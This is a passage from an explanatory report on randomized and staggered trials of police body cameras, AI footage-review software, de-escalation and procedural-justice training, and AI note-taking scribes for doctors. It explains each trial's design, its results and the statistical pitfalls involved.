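| Arrests for assaulting an officer | 1,382 | +72 | −214 to +357 | −15% to +26% |

The interval in the first row excludes any fall in the use of force greater than about 12%. A halving, as in Rialto, is more than five standard errors from the estimate. The team's other planned analysis, which adjusted for each officer's background and past record, excludes falls greater than about 4%. For complaints, the limit is about 9%. The estimates for both are slightly above zero, but the intervals are too wide to show that cameras made anything worse.

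Yokum and colleagues write that their sample was large enough to detect small effects. This is true for all uses of force combined, but not for serious force, which includes shootings, broken bones and blows to the head with a weapon. Such incidents drove the demand for cameras, but they are so rare that the trial cannot rule out a reduction of more than a third.

The trial also provides little information about how useful cameras are as evidence. Each year, investigators closed 48 complaints per 1,000 control officers for lack of facts. They closed an estimated 8 fewer per 1,000 officers with cameras, but the interval runs from 73% fewer to 40% more. A city could reasonably keep its cameras for the footage alone.

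The researchers later reanalyzed their data with various other statistical models, and a few gave statistically significant results. They advised readers to treat those results with extreme skepticism and wrote that publishing only those would have been "p-hacking", which means trying analyses until one is significant. Because their plan was already public, readers can tell which analyses they had planned.

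### Why nothing changed

The simplest explanation is that cameras don't affect behavior. A frightened or furious person may not notice a small device on an officer's chest, and an officer who wears one every day may forget it is there. Yokum and colleagues consider several reasons why they might not have detected a real effect.

The body camera trial randomized officers separately within each of Washington's seven police districts, so it amounted to seven small trials. The districts differed widely in how often officers used force, and none showed a significant effect. This partly addresses the concern that Washington may be unusual.

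Contamination is a stronger objection. Control officers attended about a third of calls alone and another third alongside an officer with a camera, so a camera was present at roughly half of the calls they went to. If a camera's presence calms everyone, comparing the two groups captures only part of the benefit. For example, if cameras cut force by 20% wherever they are present, officers who always had one would use 20% less force than before and control officers 10% less, so the gap between the groups would be only 11%. On this assumption, the trial rules out a true reduction of more than about a fifth, instead of an eighth, so it still rules out a halving.

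Yokum and colleagues also checked whether force or complaints had dropped in both groups after the cameras arrived, as they had in Rialto, and found no drop. This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than the comparison between randomized groups, because an opposing trend could have hidden a drop. But that trend would have had to cancel the cameras' effect almost exactly.

Body cameras might also have made little difference because bystanders were already filming officers with their phones. The researchers looked at force used at night, when fewer people film, and again found no effect. But the interval for nighttime force includes a reduction of a third, so this result is only weak evidence against that explanation.

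Officers may have switched the cameras off when it mattered. Yokum and colleagues doubt this because on 98% of days in 2016 the department had at least as many videos as calls attended by officers with cameras. But these are daily totals, and on many days there were far more videos than calls, so extra videos of routine stops could make up for a missing video of an arrest that turned violent.

Officers report their own use of force. A camera might make them report a shove that they would once have left out, and the extra reports could hide a real decline. The researchers think a large hidden effect is implausible. The figures for serious force support this view, because officers can hardly leave a shooting or a hospital visit out of the records, and the estimated effect of cameras on serious force is not below zero either.

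### What other camera trials found

Later trials have not restored the early optimism. *Body-worn Cameras*, a catalogue of evaluations from the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions, rates the program tested in a Milwaukee trial ineffective. Another trial in the catalogue found fewer complaints and less reported force among officers with cameras. It also found fewer complaints against officers without cameras in the same districts than against officers in districts with no cameras. The Rialto trial lacked this third group, and the result suggests that contamination occurs, at least for complaints.

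In 2020, the criminologist Cynthia Lum and her colleagues reviewed 30 body camera studies for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policy. They found no clear or consistent effect on officers' use of force. Complaints fell, but the reviewers could not tell whether encounters had improved or people had become less willing to complain.

### Software that reviews the recordings

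Footage can deter officers only if they think someone may watch it. According to Truleo's *Body Camera Analytics Shows Major Improvement in Police Professionalism* (2024), most American departments review less than 1% of their footage. Truleo sells software that analyzes an automatic transcript of each recording. It flags swearing, insults and threats, gives credit for behavior such as explaining the reason for a stop, and rates the officer's professionalism. Supervisors can send officers clips of their best moments as praise.

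The company's announcement reported that officers in Paterson, New Jersey, had tripled their use of "highly professional" language in under six months with the software. The police chief in Alameda, California, said the software helps supervisors correct bad habits and is well worth $36,000 a year, according to WBHM's *Human reviewers can’t keep up with police bodycam videos*. Neither Paterson's before-and-after figure nor the chief's opinion was based on a comparison with a control group.

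Ian Adams, who had led the Manchester trial of Draft One, ran a pre-registered randomized trial of the footage-review software Truleo with two colleagues, McLean and Alpert. It took place at the police department in Aurora, Colorado, and the sheriff's office in Richland County, South Carolina. The foundation Arnold Ventures gave Alpert's team $357,727 for a multisite experiment on automated footage review. The trial compared officers whose recordings Truleo monitored with control groups, and in Richland County the monitored deputies could see the software's assessments of them.

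The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras* reports that profanity, insults, threats and inappropriate language fell by 57% in a six-month trial with 220 Aurora officers. In Richland County's trial with 180 deputies, the rate of highly professional behavior rose by 82%, according to Truleo's announcement of the results. These gains are large, and because the trials were randomized, the officers' character or assignments are unlikely to explain them.

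The headline results concern bad behavior in one agency and good behavior in the other. Adams's explanation is that Truleo reduces bad behavior in a troubled department, such as Aurora, which was under a court-supervised reform agreement, and increases good behavior in a stable one. That may be right, but two agencies are too few to test it, and a similar explanation could have fit the opposite pattern.

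Neither the praise nor the trial determined whether agencies kept the product. Aurora let its $250,000 contract lapse in March 2024, months before the trial's results came out. CBS News' *Aurora Police Department getting new AI system to review bodycam footage* disclosed that Art Acevedo, the interim chief who had championed the software, had once worked for the company. Seattle cancelled its contract in 2023. Its police union, which had learned of the trial run from the press, accused the department of spying on officers.

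### When the tool scores its own effect

In the trial by Adams, McLean and Alpert, Truleo supplied both the treatment and the measure of professionalism. Scoring by program has real advantages. A program applies the same rule to every officer, whereas a sergeant who knows who is taking part in a trial may be generous to them. It can also score every recording, which produces enough data to make a small trial informative. By contrast, if a trial like Washington's had included 400 officers, with the same rate of force and the same length, the interval for use of force would have extended about 46% to either side of the estimate, too wide to detect any plausible effect of a coaching tool.

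The disadvantage is that officers can learn the rule. Adams told NPR, in a story republished by WBHM, that Truleo gives points for professionalism when an officer uses more than 25 words to explain something, and that some officers said they were deliberately speaking in ways the software rewards. Suppose a deputy gives explanations of that length in 20 of every 100 stops, then learns about the points and does so in 36. His rate of highly professional encounters could rise by 80%, although the extra 16 drivers may have heard only a longer version of the same sentence.

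Adams asked whether it matters if an officer has merely worked out what the software measures. Drivers may value a dutiful explanation as much as a sincere one, but finding out would require asking them, because a word count doesn't measure their opinions.

The result in Aurora is harder to dismiss because insults are harmful in themselves, so fewer of them is an improvement even if officers are only protecting their scores. Some doubt remains because Truleo can score only what officers record, and its Paterson announcement also credits the software with a 50% rise in camera activations. If monitored officers start recording more of their polite calls, the share of recordings with swearing will fall even if they swear as much as before. Researchers can check this in a trial by comparing the number and type of recordings in the two groups.

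*Artificial intelligence in police research* describes a study in which an AI program reviewed footage from an earlier randomized trial of de-escalation training. Trained human observers had already coded the footage, and all five of the program's measures correlated with their coding. This supports using software to score footage in trials of other interventions. It does not show that the scores stay accurate once officers are trying to raise them, because the officers in that footage had no reason to.

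An independent outcome therefore has to come from another source, such as blinded human review of sampled footage, a survey of drivers or the department's own records. A second randomized trial of Truleo used records as well as scores. *AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* describes the six-month trial, which randomized officers in two Arizona departments, Apache Junction and Casa Grande. Officers with Truleo were more likely to earn high professionalism ratings in both departments, but the differences were not statistically significant.

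Recorded use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction and in some analyses that combined the departments. The combined results did not consistently remain significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes, which also included complaints, stops, arrests and citations.

So far, Truleo has shown large effects on its own scores in two agencies and smaller, uncertain effects in two others. There is also limited evidence that it affects police use of force. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil liberties evaluation of the product, recommends independent testing of its claimed benefits before departments adopt it. A trial across several large departments, with force and complaints as the main outcomes, would provide such a test.

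### Randomizing the waiting list

Such a trial need not be expensive. In Washington, Yokum and colleagues describe the added cost to the police as marginally low, because the department was already buying the cameras, training the officers and keeping the records. The experiment mainly added a random draw for each district or unit and a rule that officers not chosen had to wait for cameras. By contrast, Rialto, with 54 officers, had to assign new shifts every week for a year. Police trainers in Louisville and Chicago have used a similar waiting list, under which everyone eventually receives the training.

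Records kept for other purposes also have the advantage that nobody designed them to make the product look good, but they have gaps. In Washington, the researchers could follow only the original arrest charges, so they lost track whenever prosecutors changed a charge. The city also changed its complaints procedure in June 2016, in the middle of the trial. That could have ruined a before-and-after comparison, but the change applied equally to officers with and without cameras.

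The legal deadline that created the waiting list also ended the experiment. By 2017 the department was equipping its control group, so nobody could compare officers who had worn cameras for several years with officers who had none. A city that wants to learn about lasting effects has to set the length of the wait before it signs the contract or passes the law.

Many departments never use the opportunity. Madison, Wisconsin, ran a camera pilot long after Washington had published its method. Copley, Njoku and Gelembiuk (2025), in *Report on the Madison Police Department Body-Worn Camera Pilot*, criticized the department for not running a randomized trial or tracking how much time officers spent on camera tasks.

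## Police training introduced in stages in Louisville and Chicago

Over most of 2019, police in Louisville, Kentucky, sent more than 1,000 officers on a two-day course in calming people down without force. Chicago took more than four years to teach thousands of its officers to treat the public with more respect. Neither city could spare all its officers at once, and both chose at random who went first, so the officers still waiting could serve as a comparison group. Organizations often introduce software in stages too, and researchers in Wisconsin used Louisville's design, the stepped-wedge trial, to test AI note-taking for doctors.

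### Louisville's schedule

Louisville's ICAT course trains officers to deal with people who are behaving erratically and don't have a gun. Officers learn to recognize a crisis and slow the encounter down, then practice with instructors who play roles such as a man with a knife. Engel, Corsaro and colleagues (2020) evaluated the course in *Examining the Impact of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-escalation Training*, with funding from Arnold Ventures.

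In explaining the design, Robin Engel told the Police Executive Research Forum, which developed ICAT, that everyone in a department expects to get the training, but researchers can adjust the timing. She also wanted to keep trained officers from working alongside untrained ones, which would contaminate the comparison. The researchers therefore randomized patrol divisions instead of individual officers. They sorted the nine divisions into three groups with similar numbers of officers and similar crime and arrest rates, then drew lots for the order of training. In the table, 0 means a group had not yet trained and 1 means it had.

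| Divisions | Jan 2018–Mar 2019 | Apr–Jun 2019 | Jul–Sep 2019 | Oct 2019–Apr 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 6 and 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 5 and 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 3 and 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

From April to June 2019, the researchers could compare three trained divisions with six untrained ones, and from July to September, six trained with three untrained. From October on, all nine divisions had been trained, but the data from those months still help show how much the divisions normally differ from one another.

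Training was more gradual than the table's switch from 0 to 1 suggests. Divisions 1, 6 and 8 attended classes from February 11 to May 17, but the analysis counts them as trained from April. Some officers are therefore misclassified, which makes a real effect look slightly smaller.

### What each term removes

The standard model for a stepped-wedge trial is

outcome = *group effect* + *period effect* + *treatment effect* × (1 if trained, 0 if not) + *error*

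The group effect removes every difference between groups that stays constant, such as one group working in a busier downtown. The period effect removes whatever affects all groups at the same time, such as a quiet winter or a new citywide policy. The error is everything else that changes a group's figures in a given period.

Suppose the course has no effect, but the whole city is calming down, so monthly uses of force fall by two in each of three groups from one period to the next. The first group goes 20, 18, 16, 14 and trains after the first period, so it averages 20 before the course and 16 after. The second goes 16, 14, 12, 10 and trains after the second period, so it averages 15 before and 11 after. The third goes 12, 10, 8, 6 and trains after the third period, so it averages 10 before and 6 after.

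An analyst who left out the period effect would find that monthly uses of force fell by four in all three groups and conclude that the course prevents four a month. The agreement between the groups would make this look convincing. With the period effect included, the model estimates zero, because whenever one group trained, its count fell by two and so did the counts of the groups still waiting. If the course prevented three uses of force a month, the first group's count would have fallen by five when it trained while the others fell by two, and the model would estimate three.

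Leaving out the group effect misleads in the other direction. In the second period, the only trained group has 18 uses of force a month and the two waiting groups average 12, so the course would appear to cause six more a month.

Police use of force in Louisville was already falling before the training began, so a before-and-after comparison could mistake a period effect for an effect of the training. Officers used force about 51 times a month from 2010 to 2014, about 40 times from 2015 to 2018, and about 30 times from January 2019 to April 2020. The first drop came around the time the department changed its rules on force. Force fell by 16% from 2018 to 2019, but that comparison can't show how much of the fall would have happened without the training.

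### Louisville's results

Engel and colleagues counted the people on whom officers used force each month in each of the eight geographic divisions, and the injuries that followed. The ninth division works across the whole city, so they assigned its few incidents to the division where they happened. They used a Poisson regression, which suits counts and lets effects be expressed as percentages. The coefficient for force was −0.329, which corresponds to a fall of 28.1% (e^−0.329 = 0.719). The intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

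| Outcome | Change with training | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People subjected to force | −28.1% | −44% to −8% |
| Civilian injuries | −26.3% | −44% to −3% |
| Officer injuries | −36.0% | −60% to +1% |
| Arrests | −11.5% | −17% to −5% |

Engel and colleagues describe all three falls in force and injuries as statistically significant, as does CrimeSolutions' *Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-Escalation Training*. The fall in officer injuries is 1.9 standard errors from zero, so it passes the usual test only if one assumes in advance that training could not increase injuries. Critics of de-escalation argue that it could, because officers respond more slowly to people who may be violent. The estimate gives that concern little support, since the largest increase within the confidence interval is about 1%.

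The fall in arrests complicates the result for force, because officers seldom use force without arresting someone. If the course persuaded officers to make fewer minor arrests, the fall in force is part of its effect. If arrests fell for another reason, the fairer figure is force relative to arrests, which fell by about 19%. The researchers treated the estimates for force and arrests as independent, which gives an interval from 37% less to 5% more. Engel and colleagues call the 19% fall "marginally" significant, using a one-sided test and a threshold of 10%.

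A stepped-wedge trial also needs an outcome that is recorded the same way throughout. Louisville's officers must report force that causes an injury or a complaint of injury, and any physical force beyond a simple control hold. If the department changed that rule for everyone at once, the period effect would absorb most of the change. But the design does not protect against the course changing what officers report. The injury figures are a weak check on this, because the department records injuries only in encounters where officers reported force. Shootings are much harder to leave unreported, but there were 9 in 2018 and 10 in 2019, far too few to show an effect.

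It is also unclear how the model defines its period effects, which Engel and colleagues describe as "monthly and annual". If it has one term for each month of the year and one for each year, instead of one for each of the 28 months in the study, it would only partly remove a citywide drop that began in the middle of 2019. On August 1, 2019, the department restricted traffic stops and issued new guidelines on handcuffing people who are not under arrest, which could plausibly have caused such a drop.

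### Six possible orders

The researchers formed the three groups by hand and randomized only the order in which they took the course, so there were six possible orders. If the course had no effect, the records would have been the same under any order, and the actual order would have had a one-in-six chance of showing the largest apparent fall. A test based only on this randomization therefore cannot give a p-value below 1/6, or about 0.17, however large the effect.

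Engel and colleagues obtained much smaller p-values from their regression, which uses 224 monthly counts from eight divisions. But monthly counts from the same division are not independent, just as shifts in the same Philadelphia patrol district were not. Standard errors based on so few divisions tend to be too small, so the confidence intervals in the table should probably be wider.

A single division can also sway the result. Monthly use of force fell in six of the eight divisions after training, by 16% to 52%, and rose in the other two. In Division 1, which was in the first group to train, it fell from 9.3 to 5.8, about two fifths of the net fall across all eight divisions. If something else reduced force there that spring, the model's estimate of the training effect would include much of that reduction.

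Drawing lots for each division separately, with three starting on each date, would have allowed 1,680 possible schedules instead of six. The researchers gave that up to make sure the groups were alike, which was sensible because a single draw could have put all the busiest divisions first. The other remedy is to repeat the trial elsewhere. The National Policing Institute's *Building the Evidence Base on De-escalation Training for Law Enforcement* describes the first replication, in Indianapolis, which trained about 1,700 officers from 2022 to 2023.

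Louisville did keep to its schedule. More than nine in ten patrol officers in each group had trained by the end of the group's turn. Of 40 officers the researchers checked at random, 38 were still working in the division they had trained with, so it was rare for trained officers to move to divisions still waiting for training.

### What Louisville's officers said

Officers filled in surveys just before the course, just after it, and four to six months later. More than three quarters were positive immediately afterwards. In the last survey, 63% said the strategies were useful and 57% said they would recommend the course. About a quarter of patrol officers did not answer that survey, and if they were less enthusiastic than those who did, the true figures are lower.

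Officers' opinions fell most for the course's five-step method for making decisions under pressure, which they rated as less useful on ten of eleven questions. Their attitudes toward people in crisis improved and then slipped back, but they became more reluctant to use force and remained so. Their confidence in handling people in crisis did not change, probably because it was already high.

The surveys cannot show how the course affected anyone's conduct, and they have no comparison group. It is easy to include one when training is introduced in stages. In *Training police for procedural justice*, Skogan, Van Craen and Hennessy compared the later views of trained Chicago officers with those of officers who had not yet taken the course.

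Improved attitudes do not guarantee improved behavior either. Engel and colleagues cite a randomized trial of a different de-escalation course, in Fayetteville, North Carolina, and Tucson, Arizona, where officers' attitudes improved but their behavior in the field did not detectably change. Louisville's encouraging survey results therefore could not by themselves show that force had fallen.

Nearly 90% of the sergeants and lieutenants who responded said they needed no further training or support to coach officers in the new skills, but on average they discussed those skills with their officers only one to three times a month. More than 40% of officers said their supervisors seldom or never reinforced the course.

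### Chicago's finding and its revision

Chicago's course taught procedural justice, the idea that police should exercise authority with respect, neutrality and transparency. The city gave each officer a random training date, so it had far more than three groups. George Wood, Tom Tyler and Andrew Papachristos published an evaluation in *PNAS* in 2020. According to Northwestern University's announcement, *Police training reduced complaints and use of force against civilians* (2020), the study covered more than 8,000 officers, and complaints fell by about 10% and use of force by 6% in the two years after training. The findings influenced debates about police reform.

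The economists Jonathan Roth and Pedro Sant'Anna then tried out their own statistical method on the Chicago data and found that the original analysis had failed to adjust for large differences in the size of the training groups. After some exclusions, the monthly groups ranged from 3 to 575 officers.

A hypothetical example shows how this can create a false effect. Suppose 500 officers train in May while 100 are still waiting, and both groups receive five complaints per 100 officers each month. Complaints then fall by a fifth across the city for reasons unrelated to the course. The trained group goes from 25 complaints to 20, and the waiting group from 5 to 4. The trained group's total has fallen by four more complaints than the waiting group's, so the course appears to work, even though the rate in both groups fell equally, from five to four per 100 officers. Including a period effect in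 an analysis of totals does not solve this, because it subtracts the same number of complaints from both groups despite their different sizes.

Roth and Sant'Anna worked with the original team on a correction, *Revised findings for "Procedural justice training reduces police use of force"* (Wood, Tyler and colleagues, 2021). They concluded that the evidence for a fall in force was suggestive and that there was no statistically significant evidence of a fall in complaints. Most of the estimates still pointed to an improvement, but their intervals typically included zero or very small effects. The mistake came to light because outsiders had the data, and neither an officer survey nor a reader of the published paper could have caught it.

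### When the effect changes over time

The correction also used a different way of comparing groups, because the standard model assumes that training has the same effect from the first month to the last. When groups start at different times, which statisticians call **staggered adoption**, the standard model compares groups that train later partly with groups that have already trained. That comparison is misleading if the effect on the earlier groups is still changing.

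Suppose two groups each record 20 uses of force a month and nothing else in the city changes. The course prevents two uses of force a month at first and six once officers have practiced. The group that trains first records 20, 18 and 14 over three periods, and the group that trains one period later records 20, 20 and 18. Between the first two periods, the early group falls by two and the waiting group stays level, so the estimated reduction of two is correct. Between the last two periods, the late group falls by two but the early group falls by four, so the late group seems to have got worse by two. The standard model averages these comparisons and estimates an effect of zero, although the course prevented force in every period after training.

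An effect that fades causes the opposite error. If the course prevented six uses of force at first and only two later, the early group's counts would be 20, 14 and 18, and the late group's would be 20, 20 and 14. The standard model would then estimate a reduction of eight, although the course never prevented more than six. This matters for Louisville because Engel and colleagues estimated a single effect for the whole period after training. Their surveys found that some of the change in attitudes wore off within months. If the change in behavior also wore off, 28% is an overestimate, although the researchers did not consider fading a main concern.

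Newer methods avoid the problem by comparing each newly trained group only with groups that have not yet trained. They calculate the effect separately for each group and each month, then average the results. Averaging the results by time since training shows whether the effect grows or fades.

### Getting more from a random order

The corrected comparison was sound but imprecise. Roth and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, show how to narrow the intervals when chance has set the order. In the simplest case, with one period before training and one after, the estimate is

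effect = (*difference between groups after training*) − β × (*difference between the same groups before*)

Difference-in-differences sets β to 1, which subtracts the whole earlier gap, while setting β to 0 ignores it. Because chance decided who trained first, the earlier gap would average zero over many random assignments, so any value of β gives the right answer on average. The best value depends on how well earlier complaints predict later ones. If some officers attract complaints year after year, an earlier gap will probably persist and the analyst should subtract most of it. If complaints occur more or less at random, the earlier gap was luck, and subtracting it only adds noise. Roth and Sant'Anna estimate β from the data and extend the method to many groups and periods.

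They applied it to 5,537 Chicago officers over 72 months. They excluded officers who had left the force and those in the pilot or special units, whose training had not followed the random order. The table compares their estimates with those from the type of method used in the 2021 correction. Changes are percentages of the rate before the program began, with 95% intervals.

| Outcome | Method of the correction | Roth and Sant'Anna's method |
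|---|---|---|
| Complaints | −16% (−33% to +1%) | −5% (−13% to +4%) |
| Complaints that investigators upheld | +2% (−75% to +79%) | −15% (−33% to +2%) |
| Uses of force | −25% (−46% to −4%) | −18% (−32% to −3%) |

The new interval for complaints excludes any fall of more than 13%, so the course did not transform relations with the public, though a 10% fall remains possible. Before the program, these officers used force about 280 times a month in total, so the interval for force runs from about 8 fewer uses a month to about 90 fewer. A reduction of 8 would hardly justify a day of training, but a reduction of 90 would make the course one of the better investments a police department could make.

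The 18% is larger than the 6% first announced, even though the original estimates were inflated, so the two percentages were probably calculated on different bases. The reanalysis left the findings uncertain and no longer showed an effect on complaints. Roth and Sant'Anna also estimated effects for each of the first 24 months after training and found no clear effect on any outcome.

Zheng and Zhang (2026) reanalyzed the Chicago data in *Fit CATE Once*. Their method uses a model of which officers the course affects most, and compares the real results with those from many random reshufflings of the training dates. It generally gave smaller p-values than competing tests for particular racial and ethnic groups and for groups that trained at different times. A small p-value from such a test is evidence that the course affected at least one officer, but not that the effect was large. With so many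 subgroups, a few will also look significant by chance.

*Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) reports more encouraging results from a randomized trial of intensive training at high-crime places in several cities. Trained officers were less disrespectful to people and made fewer arrests, and crime fell. Chicago's uncertain result may therefore be due more to its particular course, or to the difficulty of measuring the effect, than to a flaw in this kind of training.

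### Officers who did not wait

All these methods assume that nobody changes their behavior before training and that one officer's training does not affect another's results. The Chicago study could violate both assumptions. The city randomized individual officers, so a trained officer could share a patrol car with one who was still waiting. If the trained officer influenced the other's behavior, the estimates would be too small. Louisville avoided most of this problem by training whole divisions, but that left only three groups to compare.

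Some Chicago officers may also have volunteered to train before their assigned date, particularly toward the end of the program. Officers who volunteer early for a course on respect may already be more courteous than those who put it off, which would make the training look better than it is. When Roth and Sant'Anna left out everyone who trained in the final year, the estimated fall in force shrank and was no longer statistically significant. They also found signs that, among the remaining officers, groups with different training dates had differed in their use of force before training. They advise caution but note that one such result could arise by chance among so many checks.

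The data include the date each officer trained but not the date each was randomly assigned. With the assigned dates, the researchers could have run an intention-to-treat analysis, in which officers who volunteered to train early would have diluted the estimate slightly instead of biasing it.

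## AI note-taking in hospitals and clinics

An ambient AI scribe records the conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts the note that the doctor would otherwise type. At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), the doctor asks everyone in the room for consent, starts the recording on a phone, and finds a draft in the patient's electronic record soon after the visit. The doctor then edits and signs it. American doctors spend an average of 2.3 hours on documentation for every eight hours of patient care (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*), and they often finish it at home in the evening.

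Doctors praise these tools even more warmly than police officers praise Draft One. In a survey of British general practitioners, *Ambient AI in primary care*, 80% of the 141 users said the tool cut the time they spent creating documentation, and 70% said it reduced their mental load during consultations. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* quotes one doctor who said it was "saving me 15 min a day" and another who found it "far less time-saving than I had anticipated". The strongest praise concerns burnout. Harvard Gazette's *Physicians embrace AI note-taking technology* (2025) prominently quoted the claim that "no other intervention in our field" has such an effect. At Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, the share of surveyed users with burnout was 21 percentage points lower 84 days after they started using the tool.

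*Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026), a UCSF study, compared doctors' estimates of the time saved with the record system's logs for the same doctors. Of 252 doctors, 86.5% said the scribe had reduced their documentation time. But the size of the saving measured in the logs did not significantly predict a doctor's answer, so a doctor's report is a poor guide to whether that doctor saved time. Doctors whose documentation time had not changed had a 31% chance of saying that the scribe had reduced it "significantly", compared with 43% for doctors who saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour.

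### Two scribes at UCLA

The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested two commercial scribes, Nabla and Microsoft's DAX Copilot, from November 2024 to January 2025. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to Nabla, DAX or their usual way of working. They chose at random only among assignments that kept the three groups similar in note-writing time, burnout and clinic days per week.

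The main outcome was the time doctors spent writing notes, as logged by the record system. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the Nabla group's time per note fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. The control group, which had no scribe, also got 18 seconds faster. A hospital that gave everyone Nabla and compared the logs before and after would have credited the software with all 41 seconds. The difference between the groups was 23 seconds, or less than eight minutes a day for a doctor who writes 20 notes.

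The table shows each scribe's effect relative to the control group, with 95% intervals.

| Outcome | Nabla | DAX |
|---|---|---|
| Time writing notes | −9.5% (−17.2% to −1.8%) | −1.7% (−9.4% to +5.9%) |
| Burnout and working conditions (10 to 50, higher is better) | +2.69 (+1.14 to +4.23) | +2.83 (+1.28 to +4.37) |
| Task load (0 to 400) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) |
| Work exhaustion (0 to 4) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) |

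DAX saved no detectable time, yet its users reported slightly larger improvements than Nabla's on all three surveys. The interval for DAX includes a saving of 9%, so it may still save time. The gap between the two products is about two standard errors, which is borderline. Even so, if doctors felt better mainly because they spent less time on notes, the Nabla group should have reported more relief than the DAX group. Lukac and colleagues treat the survey results as secondary findings that larger trials need to confirm.

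### Dividing by the rate of use

Doctors in the Nabla group used the scribe in only 29.5% of their visits, and doctors in the DAX group used theirs in 33.5%. The 9.5% saving is an intention-to-treat estimate, so it averages over all the Nabla group's notes, about 70% of which the doctors wrote without it. It is tempting to work out the saving per scribed visit by dividing:

saving per scribed visit = *saving across all visits* ÷ *share of visits with the scribe* = 9.5% ÷ 0.295 ≈ 32%

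This is correct only if having the scribe did not affect the notes that doctors wrote without it, an assumption statisticians call the exclusion restriction. Randomization does not guarantee that the assumption holds, and the logs as reported are not enough to confirm it.

The same 9.5% overall saving can result from different savings on the notes written with the scribe. Suppose a doctor sees ten patients a day and normally spends five minutes on each note, or 50 minutes in all. She uses the scribe for three patients and saves 9.5% of that time, or 4 minutes 45 seconds. If the whole saving came from those three notes, each took 95 seconds less, which is the 32%. If she was also less tired by the afternoon and wrote each of the other seven notes 15 seconds faster, those seven account for 1 minute 45 seconds of the saving, and each scribed note took only 60 seconds less, or 20%. If switching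 between two ways of working instead slowed her by 15 seconds on each of the seven, each scribed note must have taken 130 seconds less, or 43%.

Even when the assumption holds, the 32% applies only to visits where doctors chose to use the scribe. They probably chose the visits it suited, so a hospital that required it for every visit would probably see a smaller saving on the others. Fewer than 10% of patients declined the recording, so in most visits without the scribe, the doctor chose not to use it.

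The division also increases the uncertainty, and the interval for the 32% runs from 6% to 58%. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a study of simulated primary care visits, found a saving of 69%. Doctors may accept drafts more quickly in a simulation because a mistake in the note can't harm a patient. The 9.5% is the relevant number for a hospital deciding whether to buy licences for all its doctors.

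### Wisconsin: a trial inside a rollout

UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, was buying licences for a scribe from the company Abridge and could not start everyone at once, so it ran the rollout as a stepped-wedge trial. The researchers enrolled 66 clinicians, mostly doctors, who wanted the tool and saw at least 20 patients a week. They randomly assigned the clinicians, within each specialty, to start in week 1, week 7 or week 13 of the 24-week trial. Because they randomized individuals, there were far more possible orders than the six in Louisville. Contamination was also a smaller concern, since one clinician's scribe does not write another's notes.

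The trial needed little new data collection. The health system already surveyed its staff with a standard questionnaire on fulfillment and burnout, and the researchers used about 1,100 earlier responses to calculate how many clinicians they needed. The record system supplied the time measurements. Afshar and Baumann list two main outcomes in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, a fulfillment score and a burnout score that combines exhaustion with feeling detached from other people. Abridge did not fund the trial.

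*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that clinicians' burnout scores fell by 0.44 points on a scale from 1 to 5, nearly a fifth of the starting average of 2.49. Fulfillment rose by 0.14 points, which was not statistically significant. The simple before-and-after comparison looks better, with the share of clinicians with high fulfillment rising from 26% to 42%. An announcement could have led with that increase, but the trial's estimate also accounts for changes among clinicians who were still waiting for the system.

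Clinicians completed 99.7% of the surveys, so the result cannot come from unhappy users failing to answer, as it might in a voluntary poll. They also used the scribe much more than clinicians at UCLA did, for a median of 71% of notes.

Clinicians with the scribe spent about 20 minutes less on notes per eight-hour day. The estimated saving on work outside clinic hours was less stable. It was 30 minutes a day at first, but that figure depended on a few extreme values created by converting every day to eight hours. For example, 30 minutes of evening work on records after a one-hour clinic counts as four hours. When Afshar and Baumann dropped the top 3% of observations, the saving shrank to 11 minutes, with an interval from 23 minutes to none. Dropping long observations can also hide a real saving, as it could have in Manchester, so the true figure may lie between 11 and 30 minutes.

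The vendor can update the scribe without telling anyone, so the software in week 15 may differ from the software in week 2. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) describes a monitor the team built to catch such changes. Over rolling two-week periods, it compared changes in note time, after-hours work and use of the scribe between visits with the tool and visits without it. The team investigated any significant shift. The monitor found no drift during the trial, according to Consultant360, but two weeks of data from 66 clinicians can reveal only fairly large shifts. Clinicians also chose which visits to scribe, and a change in their choices could look like a change in the software.

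In the pilot, which had 20 clinicians, the share of diagnosis codes supported by the note fell from 79% to 35% after a change to the hospital's own note template. Professional coders found the problem by reading notes, and accuracy recovered after the team redesigned the template and retrained users. Time in notes did not detectably change when the team fixed the template, so a hospital that monitored only time would probably have missed the failure.

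The pilot took the coders nearly 600 hours, too long to continue at a larger scale, so the team built a language model to check the codes. Its scores correlated at 0.97 with the coders' scores. That is high enough to flag suspicious batches, but the model and the coders could still disagree on many individual codes.

Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) reports that the health system expanded from 66 licences to more than 600 after the trial. The number of clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, and costs fell by $4.4 million. Those clinicians would otherwise have had a paid scribe write their notes, so the software could pay for itself even if it saved them no time.

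### Sixteen minutes in eight hours

Rotenstein and colleagues studied many more clinicians but did not randomly assign them. They used difference-in-differences to compare 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe at five American academic health systems with 6,772 who did not. At four of the five systems, clinicians opted in.

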